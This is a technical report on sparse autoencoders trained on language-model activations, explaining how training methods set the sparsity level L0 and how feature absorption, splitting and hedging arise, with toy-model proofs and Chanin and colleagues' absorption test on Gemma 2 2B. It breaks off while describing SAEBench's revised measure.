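# Feature absorption, feature hedging and the choice of sparsity level in sparse autoencoders

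## Sparse autoencoders and the settings that have to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Its single hidden layer computes a long list of values from each activation vector. Almost all of these values are zero, and the SAE rebuilds the vector from the rest. Each hidden unit, called a latent, contributes a direction to the rebuilt vector, and the full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. When training goes well, one latent might fire on mentions of Canada and another on tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads) that start with S.

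Training an SAE requires choosing its width (the total number of latents), its L0 (the average number of latents active on an input) and a training method. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used widths of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give 20 to 200 as the typical range for L0. They also explain that the choice is hard to check because nobody has labels for the features inside a language model. Researchers instead train SAEs for sparsity and accurate reconstruction of the activation, as stand-ins for correctness.

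People who download an SAE must also choose these settings or accept the ones someone else chose. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, with several widths and L0 values for many of the layers. Llama Scope, a similar suite for Llama 3.1 8B, has one L0 and two widths per layer, according to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

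### Activations as sums of directions

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $m_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The SAE's job is to recover those directions having seen only the sums.

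A model can hold more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the use of these extra directions superposition. Superposition causes interference, since an active feature also registers weakly along every direction that overlaps with its own. Interference stays low if features are rarely active, because they are then rarely active at the same time.

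Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same set-up with equally important features, states that directions have to overlap once the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

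Superposition is a leading explanation of why single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things. It also suggests a remedy, because work on compressed sensing has shown that a sparse vector can often be recovered after it is projected into fewer dimensions. SAEs attempt that recovery.

It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds in large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their small networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume linear features throughout, but cite earlier work that found some concepts laid out in circles. The word "feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and used the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular.

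### The network and its loss

For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ components and an SAE with $h$ latents, the encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of $h$ latent activations and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, the encoder direction, which determines when the latent fires. The decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts the two directions separately, so what a latent detects can differ from what it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$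 and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets (some papers don't subtract $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the input), and $\sigma$ is the activation function, which sets most latents to zero.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{a}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, $S$ is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an optional extra term, used mainly to revive dead latents, which are latents that have stopped firing. Dead latents are a problem at scale. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

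The first two terms trade off against each other. More active latents give a closer reconstruction, but if there are more latents than dimensions and any number of them may fire, there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, and nothing favours the one that matches the model's features. Some limit on activity is therefore necessary, and the training methods differ mainly in how they impose it.

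### How each method arrives at an L0

The obvious penalty is the number of active latents, written $\|\mathbf{a}\|_0$, whose average over inputs is L0. But this count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Early SAEs therefore used the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with the L1 penalty $S(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i |a_i|$ in place of the count. Gradient descent can minimize L1, but L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks every active latent and harms the reconstruction. Halving the encoder's output and doubling the decoder's weights also halves the penalty without changing which latents fire. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. L1 controls L0 only indirectly, so the trainer has to adjust $\lambda$ by trial and error to get the desired L0.

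TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, have no sparsity penalty. The activation function keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals $k$ by construction. The loss is reconstruction error plus the term for dead latents. The drawback is that a token carrying hardly any information gets as many latents as one carrying a lot.

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. For a batch of $n$ inputs, Bussmann and colleagues keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across the whole batch, so the average per input is still $k$. In their SAEs, some inputs used one latent and others more than 80. The marker that opens each text produced a cluster at the low end. Because which activations are kept for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch, Bussmann and colleagues switch after training to one fixed threshold, estimated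 from the smallest activations kept in a number of batches.

JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every latent a learned threshold of its own:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the latent's value before the activation function and $\theta > 0$ is the threshold. Suppose a latent's value is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets those false alarms through. Lowering the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ would silence them at the cost of understating every genuine activation, whereas a threshold silences them and leaves the rest alone.

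This method penalizes the true count of nonzero activations, $\lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_0$. On a single input the loss still has no slope with respect to $\theta$, but its average over many inputs does, because moving the threshold changes how many activations exceed it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that slope from the activations that fall in a narrow window around $\theta$. Their formula implies that a threshold stops moving when a borderline activation reduces the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average. L0 then depends on how many activations reduce the error enough to offset the penalty, and the $\lambda$ needed for a given L0 varies between models. To bring JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 of about 16, Bussmann and colleagues needed $\lambda = 0.004$ on GPT-2 Small and $0.02$ on Gemma 2 2B. For an L0 of 64, they needed $0.0008$ and $0.001$.

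L0 is set directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and indirectly in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. Either way, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, everyone who trains an SAE has to decide which value to aim for.

### Why L0 looked like a free choice

The standard way to compare SAEs has been to plot reconstruction quality against L0. Each training method produces a series of SAEs at different sparsities, and these trace a curve along which the error falls as more latents are allowed to fire. One method is better than another if its curve shows lower error at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such plots to show that JumpReLU matches or slightly beats TopK on Gemma 2 9B, and Bussmann and colleagues used them to show that BatchTopK beats both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small.

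Reconstruction quality is measured in several ways. One is the squared error, often divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation. Another is how much worse the language model's next-token predictions become when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. *SAEBench* reports this as "loss recovered", a scale on which replacing the activation with zeros scores 0 and the untouched model scores 1. Zeroing out an activation does so much damage that a reconstruction can score close to 1 and still make the model substantially worse. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 0.982, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

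Such a plot doesn't show which L0 is correct. The curve slopes smoothly, and every point on it looks like a reasonable tradeoff between a code that is easy to read and a faithful reconstruction. Papers compared methods at matched L0 or across a range of values, and did not need to justify the range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the resulting attitude among practitioners, most of whom expected a very high L0 to do harm but considered any sufficiently low L0 as valid as another. They report that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

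Researchers warned early on against reading too much into the curve. Gao and colleagues noted in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, yet reveal no structure. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that at low L0 a wrong dictionary can score better on it than the right one.

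### Checking latents against features

Judging a dictionary by something other than reconstruction requires distinguishing features from latents. A feature is a concept that the model is assumed to represent, and a latent is a unit of the SAE that may or may not capture a feature. Older papers use "feature" for both, which makes it awkward to say that an SAE has got something wrong.

Most of the problems covered in this report arise when features are correlated or hierarchical. Correlated features fire together more often than chance would predict, or less often if the correlation is negative. Hierarchy is a stricter case in which the child feature (such as "pig") fires only when the parent ("mammal") does, but the parent can fire without the child.

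The cleanest test uses a toy model, in which an SAE is trained on synthetic activations made from known features. The experimenter picks a set of directions, decides how often each fires and how the firings are correlated, and adds up the active directions to make each training input. The trained SAE's latents can then be compared with the true directions one by one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, one firing on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently, so any failure that appears after a change to the firing pattern comes from that change. A toy model also has a true L0, the average number of features active on an input. For example, five features that each fire 40% of the time, as in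 one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, give a true L0 of 2. Toy models are limited because building the data this way assumes the linear hypothesis.

For real models, the substitute is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a labelled concept. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token, which can be labelled without dispute. The probe's score shows how much information about the concept is linearly available, which provides a baseline for judging the SAE. It doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

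In k-sparse probing, the classifier uses only the $k$ most useful latents of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues choose them by training a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty and keeping the $k$ with the largest weights. Karvonen and colleagues keep the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. A high score at $k = 1$ means that a single latent tracks the concept. Gao and colleagues ran a version of this test with 61 labelled tasks, looking for the best single latent in each. On GPT-2 Small, the score first improved and then worsened as they raised the number of active latents. This result counts against the idea that L0 is a matter of taste, although they acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

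### When one feature becomes two latents

K-sparse probing also detects feature splitting, in which several recognisable narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in a Gemma Scope SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L", but the SAE has no single latent for "starts with L".

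Chanin and colleagues detect splits using the probe's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases caught). For the letter L, F1 jumps when the probe can use two latents instead of one, while for N it hardly changes. They count a rise of more than 0.03 from adding one latent as a split, after seeing clear cases gain between 0.05 and 0.1.

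Splitting of this kind does little harm by itself. Someone who relied on latent 7112 alone would miss every capitalised token, but this gap is easy to describe and a second latent fills it. Together, the two latents still detect "starts with L", and for some purposes a pair that also separates capitalised from lowercase tokens is more useful.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on seemingly arbitrary inputs because a more specific latent fires there and its decoder already includes the general feature's direction. In feature hedging, a latent includes components of correlated features because the SAE has too few latents, or allows too few to fire at once, to represent each feature separately.

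## How a penalty on active latents lets specific latents absorb general ones

One change to the toy model of four perpendicular features is enough to produce absorption. Chanin and colleagues made feature 1 (the child) fire only when feature 0 (the parent) fired, and kept their overall rates at 5% and 25% respectively. Features 2 and 3 stayed independent, and the SAE with an L1 penalty still recovered them exactly.

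The other two latents changed. The parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, but it kept the correct decoder direction, so inspecting its decoder alone would not reveal the problem. The child's latent still fired exactly when the child was present, but its decoder now held the sum of the two directions, so it reconstructed the whole activation by itself on those inputs. If the parent is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short", the "short" latent also adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction, and the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short".

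### What the absorbed code saves

The two codes differ only on inputs that contain the child:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active in the faithful code | Active in the absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent's latent | Parent's latent |
| Parent and child | 5% | Both latents | Child's latent |
| Neither | 75% | None | None |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Features 2 and 3 add another 0.10 in either case. Both codes reconstruct every input without error, so the reconstruction term of the loss is the same for both, but the sparsity term is lower for the code with the gap.

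A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU SAEs, would fall from $0.30\lambda$ to $0.25\lambda$. An L1 penalty falls less. Decoder directions normally have length one, but the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the child's latent has to fire at about 1.41 instead of 1. The average L1 penalty is then $(0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41)\lambda \approx 0.271\lambda$, compared with $0.30\lambda$ for the faithful code. With the coefficient that Chanin and colleagues used, $\lambda = 0.00003$, the difference is less than a millionth of a unit of loss, but it was enough to produce absorption because nothing in the loss favored the faithful code.

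This reduction in the penalty isn't available when features are independent. If feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs regardless of feature 1, then three quarters of feature 1's firings happen without feature 0. A decoder that held both directions would wrongly add feature 0 in all of those cases.

### The proof for one parent and one child

Chanin and colleagues turn the example into a proof by defining a range of SAEs that runs from no absorption to full absorption. Let $\mathbf{f}_p$ and $\mathbf{f}_c$ be the perpendicular unit directions of parent and child, and let $\delta$ be a number between 0 and 1. The encoder directions $\mathbf{e}$ and decoder directions $\mathbf{d}$ of the two latents are

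$$\mathbf{e}_p = \mathbf{f}_p - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_c, \qquad \mathbf{d}_p = \mathbf{f}_p$$

$$\mathbf{e}_c = \mathbf{f}_c, \qquad \mathbf{d}_c = \mathbf{f}_c + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_p$$

The autoencoder uses a ReLU activation and has no offsets. At $\delta = 0$ each latent represents its own feature, and at $\delta = 1$ the child's latent has fully absorbed the parent's direction.

Only two kinds of input matter, because the child never appears alone. When the input is $\mathbf{f}_p$, the parent's latent has activation 1 and the child's has 0, and the reconstruction is $\mathbf{f}_p$. When the input is $\mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c$, the parent's latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the child's has 1, which gives

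$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_p + (\mathbf{f}_c + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_p) = \mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$. If the parent appears alone with probability $P_{\text{alone}}$ and with the child with probability $P_{\text{both}}$, the average L1 cost is

$$P_{\text{alone}} + (2 - \delta)\,P_{\text{both}}$$

This falls linearly as $\delta$ rises, with slope $-P_{\text{both}}$, so more absorption means a lower loss as long as the child ever appears. Training doesn't settle at the faithful dictionary, because even a small step from it towards absorption reduces the loss.

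In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the penalty becomes $P_{\text{alone}} + (1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2})\,P_{\text{both}}$. This also keeps falling from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, though more slowly towards the end. With the toy model's probabilities, it falls from 0.30 to the 0.271 calculated above.

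### From a cheaper dictionary to a trained one

The proof compares SAEs only along one path, so a dictionary off that path might still keep parent and child separate with a lower loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, rules this out for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best code. In an optimal dictionary for such an SAE, no latent fires only when another is active.

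The reason resembles the proof above. If latent B fires only when latent A does, we can lower A slightly whenever B fires and add the missing amount of A's direction to B's decoder. The reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls, unless A and B already point the same way. This wouldn't work if B sometimes fired without A, because A is already at zero on those inputs and can't go lower. Absorption removes the overlap by turning "dog" and "labrador" into "dog other than labrador" and "labrador", which never fire together. Splitting "dog" entirely into breeds has the same effect, so the condition predicts that one or the other will happen, but not which.

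Dorrell checked a published SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used in training. On French text, German text and code, the same SAE produced violations, which tended to be hierarchical pairs. Training had apparently removed the nested pairs in its own data. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also connects absorption to hierarchy, with a theorem that absorption patterns can be partial minima of the training loss.

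But training doesn't always get near such a solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on 256 features in a 64-dimensional space, with between none and all of the features arranged in parent-child pairs. In theory, the best dictionary for a single pair has one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction. None of the 200 SAEs had a latent that met the criterion for merging two features or recovered the full set of features. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser, gave the same result.

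These SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their codes were hardly sparse. Those with 256 latents had roughly 75 to 123 active on an average input, although only four to eight features were present. They failed just as badly when no features were nested, so the experiment doesn't suggest that hierarchy is harmless. It does show that a proof about the lowest loss may not describe what a trained SAE contains, which matters here because absorption requires latents that roughly match features.

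### The same incentive without a penalty

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs fix the number of active latents and have no sparsity term, but absorption can still lower their reconstruction error by freeing an active latent to represent another feature. Suppose that two latents may fire and an input contains a parent, its child and an unrelated feature. A faithful dictionary must leave out one of the three, which gives a squared error of 1 if the features are perpendicular and of unit strength. An absorbed dictionary represents the parent and child with one latent and the unrelated feature with the other, so it makes no error.

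Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE and 12 perpendicular features. They used a larger set of features because a tiny SAE fails for other reasons when the budget is large relative to its width. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. With a budget of two latents per input, the encoder and decoder showed a clear absorption pattern.

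This is because, at these firing rates, a faithful code needs $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ active latents on average, which is over the budget, while an absorbed code needs only 1.90. With a budget of 3, both codes would have fit, and the loss would not have favored either.

Making the parent's latent fire more weakly reduces an L1 penalty, but it doesn't help meet a limit on the number of active latents, because the latent counts toward that limit until it stops firing altogether.

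### Partial absorption

In the basic toy model every feature fires at a strength of exactly 1, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent no longer fell completely silent whenever the child was present. They call this partial absorption:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
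| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A latent that has absorbed its parent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't adjust when the parent's strength changes and the child's doesn't. The figures imply that the child's latent here supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time it fires. The parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the parent's strength is below 0.78, the parent's latent doesn't fire. The L1 penalty is still lower than for a faithful code.

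Under partial absorption, the parent's latent still activates on most inputs with the child, but at a fifth of its normal strength or less. Anyone using the latent as a detector would miss these inputs with any threshold set on ordinary cases.

Absorption doesn't need a perfect hierarchy either. In another variant, the parent was present for only 95% of the child's firings. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 in this kind of set-up stops the parent's latent from firing at all on inputs with both features. The SAE then reconstructs a child that appears alone as roughly half child and half parent, a large error on a rare input in exchange for a sparser code on a common one.

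This puts more concepts at risk of absorption. Strict hierarchies are common in language, since every "X is a Y" creates one, and near-hierarchies are even more common.

### Why tying the weights removes the effect in the toy model

Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. The parent latent's decoder direction matches the parent feature, but its encoder direction also has a negative component along the child feature, which keeps the latent from firing when the child is present. The child latent's encoder direction matches the child feature, but its decoder direction also includes the parent feature. An SAE with tied weights can't represent this pattern because each latent must use the same direction for encoding and decoding.

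In the four-feature model, a tied SAE recovers parent and child correctly because mixing the two features would raise the average L1 penalty. The nearest equivalent of full absorption gives the latents the directions $(\mathbf{f}_p - \mathbf{f}_c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c)/\sqrt{2}$. An input with both features then activates only the second latent, at 1.41. But an input with the parent alone activates both latents at 0.71, which raises its penalty to 1.41. Since the parent is alone on 20% of inputs, the average L1 penalty is 0.354, compared with 0.30 for the faithful code.

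By the same arithmetic, however, the mixed directions incur a lower penalty once the child is present on more than about 41% of the parent's inputs, so tying doesn't guarantee the right directions even for two perpendicular features. In superposition, with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, a tied SAE still recovers the right directions, but its reconstruction is no longer perfect. A latent that reads along its own decoder direction also picks up interference from other features, which an untied encoder can correct for.

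### A threshold for replacing a whole family by its parent

In the proof for one parent and one child, any positive penalty favours absorption, so there is no threshold. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for a threshold penalty, but for a different effect that they also call absorption, in which the dictionary represents a whole family, such as apple, banana and pear, by the single direction "fruit" and drops the differences between the members.

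Their model has a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ and a set of children

$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{v} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

where the $\mathbf{r}_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ from their parent. If $k$ children are active at once (this $k$ has nothing to do with the TopK budget), the activation is $k\mathbf{v}$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $\mathbf{r}_i$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent.

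A dictionary with a latent for each child makes no error and pays $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent pays $\lambda$ once, fires at strength $k$ and misses every $\alpha\,\mathbf{r}_i$, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, or

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children are active, then $\lambda_c = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is lower with the parent latent (1.15) than with the child latents (1.20), while at $\lambda = 0.35$ it is lower with the child latents (1.05) than with the parent (1.10). The threshold is 0.5 with two active children and approaches $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ as the number of active children grows.

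With one active child the threshold is infinite, because a single child latent already reconstructs the input with one activation and no error. The word "short" is such a case, since a single specific feature is present together with its parent. The formula therefore doesn't help predict when a "starts with S" latent will have gaps. Each child latent in this model also already contains the parent's direction, as an absorbed latent does in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, so *HiPACE* counts as free of absorption a solution that looks much like the one they call absorption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict gaps in a latent's firing.

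Their synthetic tests support the formula under its own assumptions. In all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, the penalty at which using the parent gave the lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two active children was within about 5% of the prediction. This mainly checked the algebra, since it compared the losses of the same two codes and trained no SAE. In a harder test with trained TopK SAEs, the crossover came within one unit of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases. The four misses all involved families of 16, where the SAE kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences.

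The tests on a real model, Pythia-160m, are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues estimated a threshold for each of 50 noun families from WordNet, a database of word relations, using the size of the family in place of the number of active children. Their measure of absorption, which they had committed to in advance, was the share of a family's examples on which the same latent fired most strongly. A family with a higher threshold should absorb less, so they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and absorption, but they found +0.41. They attributed the wrong sign to family size, which affects both the measure and the estimated threshold.

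They then developed a new measure, the gap between how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and how well they match the children. After controlling for family size, they found that its correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They then applied the same method, unchanged, to families they had not used before and found correlations of −0.61 and −0.91. They did not find these correlations in groups of unrelated words.

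The check on new families makes chance an unlikely explanation for the correlation, but the correlation only weakly supports the theorem. Once family size is controlled for, the estimated threshold varies only with how much a family's members differ. The correlation then means that the dictionary favours the shared direction more in families whose members are alike, which one might expect without any theory of penalties. The families at each layer also came from a single SAE with a fixed budget of 32 latents, so the test never moved the sparsity across a threshold. In a separate experiment at layer 6, adding the parent's direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to output the parent category, but adding a child's direction had an effect of the same size.

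*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which introduced the term, found that hedging mixes an extra feature into a latent's encoder and decoder directions about equally, whereas absorption makes them differ. A latent that hedges can therefore have a cosine close to 1 between the two directions. *HiPACE* wrongly describes hedging as a mismatch between these directions, and dismisses it as an explanation because their median cosine was 0.94, but that value doesn't rule hedging out.

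## Testing a trained dictionary for absorption

Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe detects the S in the model's activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", activates instead.

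The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Browsing latent 6510's top-activating examples wouldn't reveal that it fails to fire on "short", because those examples only show where a latent fires.

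To find out whether Gemma uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation: they set one latent at a time to zero and measured how the model's output changed. Their prompt gives some words with their first letters (T for "tartan", M for "mirth") and ends with a word whose letter the model has to supply. They apply the SAE at that last word and add its reconstruction error back in, so that the output changes only when they change a latent. The quantity they track is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct letter minus its average score for the 25 wrong ones:

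$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Zeroing latent 1085 on "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

Latent 1085 also carries the meaning of "short", so the effect might have come from some other part of its direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation after removing the component along the probe direction $\mathbf{p}$ from the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$:

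$$\mathbf{d}' = \mathbf{d} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, so removing its component along the probe leaves more than 99% of its length. Yet the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the model's information that "short" starts with S comes from that small component.

Gaps like this one could also affect steering. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name the wrong letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. This changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption is one possible reason, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

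### The test step by step

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a test that gives each SAE an absorption rate:

1. Train a probe for each letter on tokens that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space. Use 80% of the tokens for training and keep the rest for the test.
2. Find the main latents for each letter by k-sparse probing, adding latents as long as the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. Ordinary feature splitting then doesn't register as a failure.
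3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, pick 200 at random.
4. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on these tokens. Chanin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which approximates the effect from the slopes of the model's output and avoids a separate run for every latent.
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect lowers $m$ by at least 1.0 more than the next latent does, and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
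6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S tokens, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of the misses meet the thresholds. The absorption rate is then 6%, even though absorption accounts for 40% of the misses.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases. They say an F1 jump of 0.01 to 0.05, a lead of 0.5 to 3.0 or a cosine cut-off of 0 to 0.05 would work about as well. The cosine cut-off mainly saves computing time by ruling out clearly unsuitable candidates before the ablation. It is a weak filter because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Most of the evidence for absorption therefore comes from the ablation.

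The test probably undercounts absorption because it excludes tokens on which a main latent still fires weakly, as in partial absorption, and tokens on which several latents share the missing direction.

### How absorption varies with L0, width and model

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The absorption rate rose as L0 fell and was higher in the wider SAEs. The rate had no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17, but it differed greatly between letters.

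The effect of L0 fits the mechanism, since using one fewer active latent helps more when the limit on activity is tighter. Width plausibly has its effect because a wider dictionary has room for more latents devoted to single words, each of which can absorb the feature for a letter.

They also trained their own L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B (L0 between 27 and 110) and Qwen2 0.5B (L0 between 25 and 50), and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. All of these showed absorption, so it is not peculiar to Gemma or to JumpReLU. But they trained too few SAEs, at too few settings, to rank the models or training methods.

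Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends with the revised measure described below. In their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell as L0 rose and increased with width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for one training method. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it kept increasing with width up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The patterns differed substantially on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of concepts such as spelling, so the test may not suit small models.

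A higher L0 and a smaller width both reduce absorption, then, but Chanin and colleagues doubt that tuning either is enough to remove it.

### SAEBench's revised measure

The ablation test doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model's attention moves the spelling information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that, zeroing a latent at the word's position has little effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything.

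*SAEBench* replaces the ablation with a measure of how much each latent adds along the probe direction, an option that Chanin and colleagues had already outlined. If latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and unit decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's unit direction, the latent's contribution is

$$c_i = a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$$

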